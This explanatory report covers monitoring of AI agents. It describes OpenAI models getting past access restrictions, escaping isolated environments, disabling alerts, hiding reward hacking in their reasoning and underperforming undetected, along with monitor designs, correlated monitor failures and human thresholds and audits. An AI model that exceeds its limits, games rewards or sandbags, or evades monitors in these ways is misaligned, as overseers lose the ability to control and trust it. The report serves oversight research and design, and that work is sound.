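A few months later, OpenAI stopped using one of its models because of problems that earlier tests hadn't revealed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When it reached a restriction, it often kept looking for a way past it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

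In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour it got past the restrictions on outside access and published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't make the method private again, because other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it.

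In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a prohibited result. OpenAI concluded that checks on single actions were no longer enough for such long runs.

The developer paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

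Approval fatigue is a risk here too, since a user who has seen ten false alarms may resume an eleventh run without much thought. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious, then tuned them to interrupt less often. The company didn't publish a false-positive rate.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no counts. The model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing again, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructions were imperfect. The replay is also a weak test of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure, because failures from the same period of use had guided their design.

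The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a test of a monitor should count the damage an action could have done, since a similar command might succeed another time.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI can count only the circumvention it detects.

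In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for pausing the model and publishing the details, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions. Monitoring alone leaves that tendency in place, and a more capable model may get better at avoiding detection. OpenAI tried to change the tendency itself with extra training, but the replay doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

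### Wider coverage after July 2026

In March, OpenAI reported almost complete monitoring of internal coding work. That figure didn't cover the hacking tests in which its agents began their July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its misalignment monitors weren't active in those tests. A company can therefore monitor nearly all of one kind of work while its most dangerous agents run unmonitored.

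OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced wider monitoring in August. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by the end of October the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex, as well as every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

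OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring, each more expensive than the last. The details in the table come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Suspicious activity goes to the AI reviewer, with a random 5% of the rest |
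| AI reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
| Investigating agent | The wider run and the purpose of the task | The agent reconstructs events and, for some work, can alert people directly |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | A security investigator, also an AI, decides whether to alert a person |

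The random 5% lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewer finds ten real problems in that sample, the probes probably let through about 200, of which the reviewer never saw about 190. The estimate leaves out any problems that the reviewer also misses. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewer.

Network logs are useful because an agent's own record can be incomplete or false, as METR found in the July incident. A fake tool result in that record wouldn't change a separate log of the connections the agent made.

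High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. In September a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

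This is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, because the monitor was watching a live run whose outcome nobody knew. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real breach. Neither result shows how often a monitor would miss a problem.

The only published outside test was of an older version. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a three-week exercise found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July.

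An alert can also fail even when the monitor works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering those alerts. Agents shouldn't have permission to change the alerts about their own work.

### Reading an agent's written reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests and writes "I can't fix the fault, so I'll change the test". A monitor can then raise the alarm before the agent edits anything. Without that sentence, the edit might look like routine maintenance. OpenAI's long-running model similarly wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was getting around a control.

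This monitoring depends on the model still writing down what matters. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports.

Training is one source of the fragility. If an agent earns a reward for passing the tests but loses it whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, training may teach it either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning, according to NDTV Profit. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example. This removes the incentive to hide cheating, but the agent is still rewarded for it, so OpenAI has to discourage cheating in some other way.

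GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made the problem more pressing. The Stack noted that the model's system card, OpenAI's account of its tests and risks, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information. It is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains. On a measure of this control, Sol scored 16.1% and Astra scored 60.9%, according to Forkast, a trade publication.

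When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it managed to underperform deliberately in evaluations without being detected and sometimes evaded the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so it doesn't show that Astra hides in ordinary work. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in innocent-looking text.

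Monitoring an AI's actions instead of its reasoning would help detect sabotage, which has to change something, but would help much less with deliberate underperformance, where the only visible sign may be a mediocre answer.

Weaker monitoring also makes apparent improvements harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, flags would fall by half with no improvement in behaviour. Astra respected restrictions better in other OpenAI tests, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags isn't enough to measure it.

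OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports research with colleagues there on two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Stronger base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase the second. Neither measure shows directly what monitors miss, but the results suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

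Astra uses one such architecture, a looped Transformer, which can repeat some of its internal processing before it produces each piece of text, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might go further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose ground to one that doesn't.

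The activation probes are a possible alternative, because they examine the model's internal activity and don't need it to write anything. But OpenAI is still testing whether they can detect kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't seen before.

### Computing cost, privacy and missing infrastructure

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely by kind of work. By November OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

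Monitoring in layers can reduce the computing needed. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what it flagged. Those classifiers look for forbidden content in a model's output, which is easier than following a long run.

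The same arithmetic applies to monitors that review whole runs. Suppose a light check of all traffic adds 0.5% to the cost, a full review of all traffic would add 20%, and the light check flags 3% of traffic for full review. The two stages together add 0.5% + (3% × 20%), or 1.1%. Fully reviewing a random 5% of the unflagged traffic would add nearly another percentage point, almost doubling the added cost, but without that sample the company wouldn't know what the light check was missing.

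Monitoring whole runs requires records as well as computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose AI agents verify new customers' identities and pull their credit histories. Storing every step would be expensive, and the bank wouldn't have all the records because parts of the process run on other companies' systems. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed.

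A complete record is also a privacy risk, since it can include customers' financial details or an employee's private messages. OpenAI's internal system shows people only the interactions the monitor has flagged. For outside users of Astra, the company doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This protects privacy, but at a small firm with no security team, the only person who receives the alert may be the person who started the agent.

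Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is building ways to monitor them. The share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. These facts don't show how many companies lack adequate monitoring, but the gap in OpenAI's monitoring in July supports the argument, because few companies have more money or expertise to devote to it.

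Some rules already depend on monitoring infrastructure being in place. The Australian Government's technical standard requires agencies to monitor their agents continuously and recommends a central "control tower" to oversee them. It lists sequences of actions and exchanges between agents among the things that monitoring may include. But it sets no maximum delay or miss rate, so an agency might meet the requirement with a monitor too slow to prevent anything.

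Until better tools exist, Srikumar and Nguyen suggest concentrating monitoring on the riskiest agents. They contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. This is sensible if the company judges risk by the agent's permissions as well as its task. An agent that can only read meeting notes needs little monitoring, but it needs much more if it can also e-mail the summary outside the company.

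## When the monitor and the monitored system make the same mistakes

Constant monitoring won't catch an agent's mistakes if the monitor makes the same ones. The agent and the monitor are usually both language models, often from the same supplier. A second check adds protection only where it catches what the first one misses, so how often the two miss the same mistakes can matter as much as how often each one misses.

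### What overlap does to the miss rate

Suppose that either of two checks can stop an action. The share of harmful actions that get past both is:

joint miss rate = ab + r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses across harmful actions. If r is 0, a miss by one check doesn't change the chance that the other will miss the same action, and the rate at which both miss is a × b. The table shows two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions.

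| Correlation (r) | Joint miss rate | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check is still worth having because it stops almost half of the harmful actions that get past the first. But a company that assumed the two checks were independent would expect 10 of every 1,000 harmful actions to get past both, when 55 would.

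Wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently leads to a bigger error when there are more layers. Five independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. This makes "defence in depth" attractive, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the calculation relies on independence. If one harmful action in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all five share, the joint miss rate can't fall below 0.1%, however many similar safeguards the company adds.

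A low correlation between two checks' misses isn't enough to make the second check useful. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the correlation between human and AI misses works out to only about 0.09, but the testers added little because they missed so much on their own.

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

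Even checks with nothing in common will tend to miss the same cases if some cases are harder than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful actions are easy to spot and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each check misses 55%. Each check then misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, about 33 actions get past both checks, compared with 10 if their misses were independent across all 1,000.

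### How often language models err together

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, is how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 91%, CAPA is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5, the same overlap as r = 0.5 in the table above.

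Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if wrong answers were random. Among 71 models answering another 14,042 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture overlapped more, but accurate models made similar errors even without those connections. One model from Google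 and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

These percentages are better evidence that models share particular misconceptions than they are of the value of r. They leave out how often both models get the same question wrong. When a monitor can only label actions "harmful" or "harmless", there is only one possible wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

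Two papers from 2026 directly measured the correlation between errors made by AI judges (models that assess text). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

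A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. The majority view of 100 people was treated as the right answer, which is debatable when a sentence is ambiguous. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

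Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, asking each to pick the better of two answers. Their results for 400 pairs of answers include five small open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
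| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies were the most accurate but also made the most similar errors. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71%, and the correlation was 0.60. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.56 runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

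Forecasting errors can overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These errors measure how far each forecast was from the outcome, so their correlation can't be used directly in the joint-miss formula.

The judges' correlations don't strictly measure how often models miss the same harm, because they cover every kind of error. None of these experiments had a model monitor an agent at work. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* looked at gates for agents' actions, but couldn't establish how much the difficulty of individual cases contributed to shared failures. For now, a company can reasonably assume a correlation of around 0.5 between two leading models when planning, but it should replace that figure with its own measurement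 as soon as it can.

### Judges that favour their own kind

An agent and its monitor might both have learned from an outdated manual that a certain command makes a backup before deleting files. Because of this shared ignorance, the monitor would approve the command whoever issued it. A monitor shows favouritism if it judges an action more leniently when the action comes from itself or a similar model. Both problems raise the miss rate, but they need different remedies.

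Many studies of AI judges don't separate favouritism from shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Favouritism could explain this, but so could shared mistakes, because a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

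The result in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) is similarly ambiguous. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models were more likely to choose their own. This may be favouritism, or the models may just be repeating their original mistake. Work by Panickssery and colleagues, summarised in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), is better evidence of favouritism. They found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text.

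The cleanest test is in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which showed monitors the same action either as something they had done earlier in the conversation or as new material from a user. Across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, monitors more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when these were presented as their own. The monitor had the same information in both cases, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Simply telling the monitor that the same model had produced the action didn't cause the bias.

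The practical advice is to run the check in a fresh session. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, uses a second Codex agent instead of asking the first to assess itself. This should reduce an agent's leniency toward its own work, but the second agent may have learned the same outdated information and so make the same mistakes.

Having judges reason at greater length is also only a partial solution. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning made them less likely to choose their own wrong answers. In Kohli's experiment, though, step-by-step reasoning raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

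### Shared information, suppliers and outages

Two monitors can make the same mistake even if their models have nothing in common. If neither can see what a project's "make clean" command deletes, both may approve the command. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) makes the related point that a company using AI models it doesn't own may have a capable monitor but lack the logs, or the view of the agent's tool calls, that the monitor needs. Buying a second monitor won't provide that information.

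Two checks can also share a weakness in a particular language. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of transliterated Telugu, an Indian language, which may get past both the check on a request and the check on the reply. Miss rates measured in English would badly underestimate the risk. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety design, identifies shared training data, policy categories and infrastructure as other common weaknesses. For instance, if two monitors use the same list of forbidden actions, both may miss a danger that isn't on it.

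An outage can remove several checks at once. Suppose two independent checks each miss 1% of harmful actions, so only 0.01% get past both. Now suppose both checks run on the same cloud service, which is down 0.5% of the time, and the agent keeps working without them. The share of harmful actions that get past both rises to about 0.51%, or 51 times as much, almost all of it during outages. Improving either check would make hardly any difference. Having the agent stop whenever the checks are unavailable would solve the problem, though some work would be lost.

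### A weaker monitor over a stronger agent

Stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a company might choose a weaker monitor. Hossain and colleagues' figures offer some support for this. The average error correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

Suppose a leading model is wrong in 8% of cases. If a second model with the same error rate checks it, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in 4.8% of cases. If the second model is instead a small one that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, both will be wrong in only 3.6%. The small model is therefore the better backup, even though it is less accurate. But if it is equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless actions, it will also block about a third of the harmless ones, which few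 companies would tolerate.

A weak monitor is much less promising when the agent is working against it. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a contest between players with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Engels considers a chain in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates for the overseers were:

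| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger. They also varied widely between games, which matters as much as how low they were. In Engels's framework, a player's skill at overseeing rises with its general ability, but levels off where the task is so hard or so easy that extra ability doesn't help. A modest model may be able to check whether an agent deleted a file that wasn't on an approved list, but have almost no chance of finding a flaw that a much stronger model has hidden in a large program.

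These estimates come from games in which one side is trying to beat the other. An agent that has misunderstood a refund policy isn't trying to beat anyone, so the success rates don't measure how often a monitor would miss mistakes in ordinary work.

### Kolt's objection

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt calls the use of AI agents to monitor other agents "promising—though potentially perilous", because the monitors are "susceptible to the same risks as other AI agents". He adds that if monitoring makes people trust and rely on agents more, a failure could have broad and lasting effects. But he doesn't want to go back to people checking everything, which he considers impractical and contrary to the purpose of using agents.

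Kolt also observes that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them. That is true of an alert nobody acts on, but less so of a gate that blocks an action or a monitor that automatically pauses a run.

Two systems can be prone to the same kinds of error without making the same error on the same action. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI can replace human inspection of code, proposes using several reviewers with different models and instructions, and approving a change only if they all agree. It concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots.

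Checks can also differ in the information they receive and the method they use. Information may matter more than the choice of model. Caper, the gate that shows its reviewer a command's effects, prevented far more hidden harm than the gate it replaced, although both used the same reviewing model. Kolt's objection is therefore strong against several similar models reading the same record, but weaker against checks that fail for different reasons.

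### Which differences help

**Different model families** reduce shared errors less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Gemini models. Kohli found a small benefit on average, but the two most similar judges, Claude and Gemini, were from different families. Studies can also mistake a reviewer's ability for independence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had models from other companies review 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, and cautions that its design doesn't separate the two.

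How a company combines its monitors' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A gate can avoid this by stopping an action whenever any monitor objects, but this causes more false alarms. If five monitors each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they would flag 4.9%.

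Fixed rules are often a better second check than another model. Suppose a payment limit stops only half of harmful payments, but its misses are uncorrelated with those of a monitor that misses 10%. Together, they miss 5% of harmful payments, slightly fewer than two 10% monitors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. But the rule may not be independent of the monitor, because a person who writes both the payment limit and the monitor's instructions may overlook the same danger in each.

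Restricted permissions avoid part of the problem by making some harmful actions impossible. An agent with no access to the customer database can't delete it, even if two monitors would both have missed the deletion. *SAGE* recommends a similar separation for the monitors, so that a faulty one can't grant access. But permissions can't prevent every harmful action. An agent allowed to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one. In an illustrative calculation, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assumes that access controls stop 98% of unauthorised retrieval and none of the other kinds of attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for agents, also notes that limiting what an agent can reach doesn't settle what it has authority to do.

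People need to check samples to find out whether any of this is working. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error shared by every judge produces no disagreement. A company that escalates only the cases on which its monitors disagree will therefore miss the ones they all get wrong.

People also make shared mistakes, but perhaps fewer. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and reading sentences is easier than reading an agent's commands.

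The sample should be used to measure the errors that monitors share, as well as each monitor's accuracy. Average correlation can be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues altered their data so that one group of judges failed together, the average correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though their majority decisions became less reliable.

A direct count of the harmful actions that both monitors miss is harder to misread. A company might test two monitors, each with a 10% miss rate, on 200 actions that people have confirmed are harmful. It should expect about two actions to get past both monitors if their misses are independent, and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. That difference is large enough to reveal a serious overlap, provided that the test actions resemble the ones the company's agents are likely to take.

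## What people decide: standards, thresholds, audits and responsibility

A company can test its monitors to learn how many harmful actions get past them, but somebody still has to decide how many are acceptable. Advocates of AI monitoring leave such decisions to people, who are supposed to "set the standards". In practice, this involves at least seven tasks, which usually fall to different people.

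A hypothetical furniture wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay 2,000 supplier invoices each working day, or about 40,000 a month. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, then sends the money. A separate AI monitor scores every payment before the agent sends it.

| Task | Decision at the wholesaler | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Which invoices the company will pay | Finance director |
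| Set permissions | What the agent can do without asking | Head of IT |
| Choose thresholds | How suspicious a payment must be before the system holds it | Finance director |
| Decide escalated cases | Whether a held payment is genuine | Payments clerk |
| Audit what the monitor passed | Which unflagged payments to check, and how | Internal auditor |
| Change the system | Whether to repair, restrict or switch off the agent | Finance director and head of IT |
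| Answer for harm | Who explains the loss and pays for it | The company and its directors |

Only the clerk has to keep up with the agent. The others can take days over a decision, but a mistake in a rule or threshold can affect thousands of payments before anyone notices.

### Rules and permissions

"Pay suppliers promptly" and "don't pay suspicious invoices" are both sensible instructions, but they conflict whenever a slightly odd invoice is due. The agent will decide which instruction takes priority if the finance director doesn't.

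A better rule specifies the evidence it requires. Fraudsters often pose as a real supplier and ask a customer to send money to a new bank account. The wholesaler could require a clerk to phone the supplier before the first payment to any new account. The clerk would use a number that was on file before the request arrived, so a convincing e-mail wouldn't be enough to get the payment approved.

Permissions can enforce the limits people set. If only a clerk can change a supplier's bank details, an AI agent that pays suppliers can't send money to a new account by mistake. The agent also shouldn't be able to alter its own spending limit or the records an auditor will use.

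Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, and says some actions should always need approval. Success in one class doesn't count as evidence for another. Six months of correct payments to regular suppliers would therefore be a reason to raise the agent's limit for those suppliers, but not to let it approve new ones.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the monitor estimates the probability that a payment is harmful. If the wholesaler lets the payment through, its expected loss is that probability multiplied by the cost of a miss. If it blocks the payment, its expected loss is the probability that the payment is harmless multiplied by the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper when the first figure is larger than the second, which gives this rule:

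block when probability of harm > cost of a false block ÷ (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

If a false block wastes $5 of a clerk's time and a miss loses $50,000, the threshold is 5 ÷ 50,005, or about 0.01%. The wholesaler should therefore hold a payment even if it is 99.9% sure the payment is genuine. Holding 1,000 such payments would cost about $5,000, while letting them all through would lose an average of $50,000.

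The threshold changes a great deal with the payment:

| Payment | Cost of a false block | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, impossible to recover | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| $50,000, of which the bank can recover 90% | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| $50,000, with a $500 cost if it is late | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| $200, impossible to recover | $5 | $200 | 2.4% |

A single threshold for every payment would hold far too many small ones or far too few large ones.

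The formula requires calibrated scores, meaning that about one in 10,000 of the payments scored at 0.01% is harmful. Suppose the monitor gives a score of 0.005% to a group of $50,000 payments, of which one in 2,000 is harmful. The wholesaler would let them all through at an expected loss of $25 each, when holding them would have cost about $5 each.

Calibration is very hard to check at such low probabilities. Among 100,000 payments correctly scored at 0.01%, only about ten would be harmful. If the wholesaler makes 50 payments of that size a day, it would need eight years to collect 100,000. It would do better to have people approve all 50 and use the monitor's scores for smaller payments. At ten minutes per approval, this would take less than two people's work.

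People also have to agree on the costs, which they may reasonably dispute. The $5 covers the clerk's time, but not the trouble for a small supplier who can't pay wages because the money is late. The finance director should decide whether to count that, rather than the engineer who installs the monitor. People can also use the formula in reverse to find the values behind an existing threshold. For example, Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers would minimise total costs only if a wrongful ban were 19 times as costly as a missed fraudster.

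Finally, the formula assumes that blocking a payment prevents the harm. If a clerk reviews each held payment and releases half of the harmful ones, holding a payment prevents only half as much loss on average. The threshold for a $50,000 payment then doubles to about 0.02%.

### Deciding escalated cases before the queue grows

The clerk can be useful because they can get evidence that the monitor doesn't have. For example, a three-minute phone call to the supplier may settle a question that rereading the invoice can't.

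The call achieves nothing if the clerk's decision doesn't control the payment. Jarmak distinguishes a gate from an advisory review, in which a person can record a rejection while the action remains possible. At the wholesaler, this could happen if the clerk's "reject" button closed the alert but left the invoice in the agent's list of unpaid bills. The company should reject some test payments and then check whether any money left the bank account.

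Time is the other difficulty. If each case takes ten minutes, one clerk can decide 36 in six working hours. A queue will form even if fewer than 36 alerts arrive, because several may come at once and some cases take much longer than others. A standard formula for queues gives the average wait:

average wait = time per case × alerts per day ÷ (cases the clerk can decide per day − alerts per day)

| Alerts per day | Average wait before the clerk starts a case |
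|---|---|
| 18 | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 50 minutes |
| 33 | 110 minutes |
| 35 | nearly six working hours |
| 36 or more | keeps growing |

These are long-run averages for alerts that arrive at random and cases that vary widely in length. Going from 27 alerts to 33 increases the work by less than a quarter but more than triples the wait, which is a good reason not to plan for a clerk to be busy all day.

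If 48 alerts arrive each day and the clerk can decide only 36, the backlog grows by 12 a day. After 20 working days, 240 payments are waiting, almost seven days' work for the clerk, and suppliers are calling about their money. The finance director might then set the system to release any payment that has waited a full day, but a quarter of the flagged payments would then be released without review. A fraudster who learned of the rule could fill the queue with dozens of odd but harmless invoices so that a fraudulent one is released unread.

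The delay also changes the threshold. A false block that means a week's wait instead of a five-minute interruption may cost $200 rather than $5, which would raise the threshold for blocking a $50,000 payment to 0.4%. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but let more fraud through. That may be the right choice, but the finance director should make it openly, so that it isn't left to a tired clerk skimming the queue.

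The clerk could also review cases in order of expected loss. A payment with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $500, so the clerk should review it before one with a 20% chance of losing $300, which has an expected loss of $60. Less urgent cases still need a maximum waiting time, after which the system cancels the payment or sends it to someone else. If the backlog keeps growing, the company has to hire help or slow the agent down.

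### Auditing what nobody flagged

The clerk never sees the payments that the monitor wrongly passes, so an auditor has to look for those. The auditor takes a random sample of unflagged payments and compares each one with outside evidence, such as a signed delivery note, rather than with the agent's own record.

Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 payments and finds no harmful ones. If 0.1% of all payments were harmful, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of payments are harmful. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.

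Even at 0.1%, about 40 of the month's 40,000 payments could be harmful, and if they averaged $5,000 each, the wholesaler would lose $200,000 a month. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean samples. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful payment. If the auditor misses half of them, the upper limit doubles.

A random sample is even less useful for measuring how well a monitor or reviewer catches harm. Jarmak gives an example in which 2% of cases are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains only two defects. Missing one cuts the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. Jarmak suggests instead testing 40 routine cases, 40 borderline ones and 40 defective ones, then weighting the results to match the real proportions.

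For very rare harms, the company may not have 40 real examples, so it has to make some. The wholesaler's auditor could plant 60 false invoices among the real ones, with bank details for an account the company controls. If the monitor flags all 60, the auditor can be 95% confident that its miss rate for that kind of fraud is below about 5%. Flagged invoices go to the clerk, so the exercise also tests whether the clerk makes the phone call.

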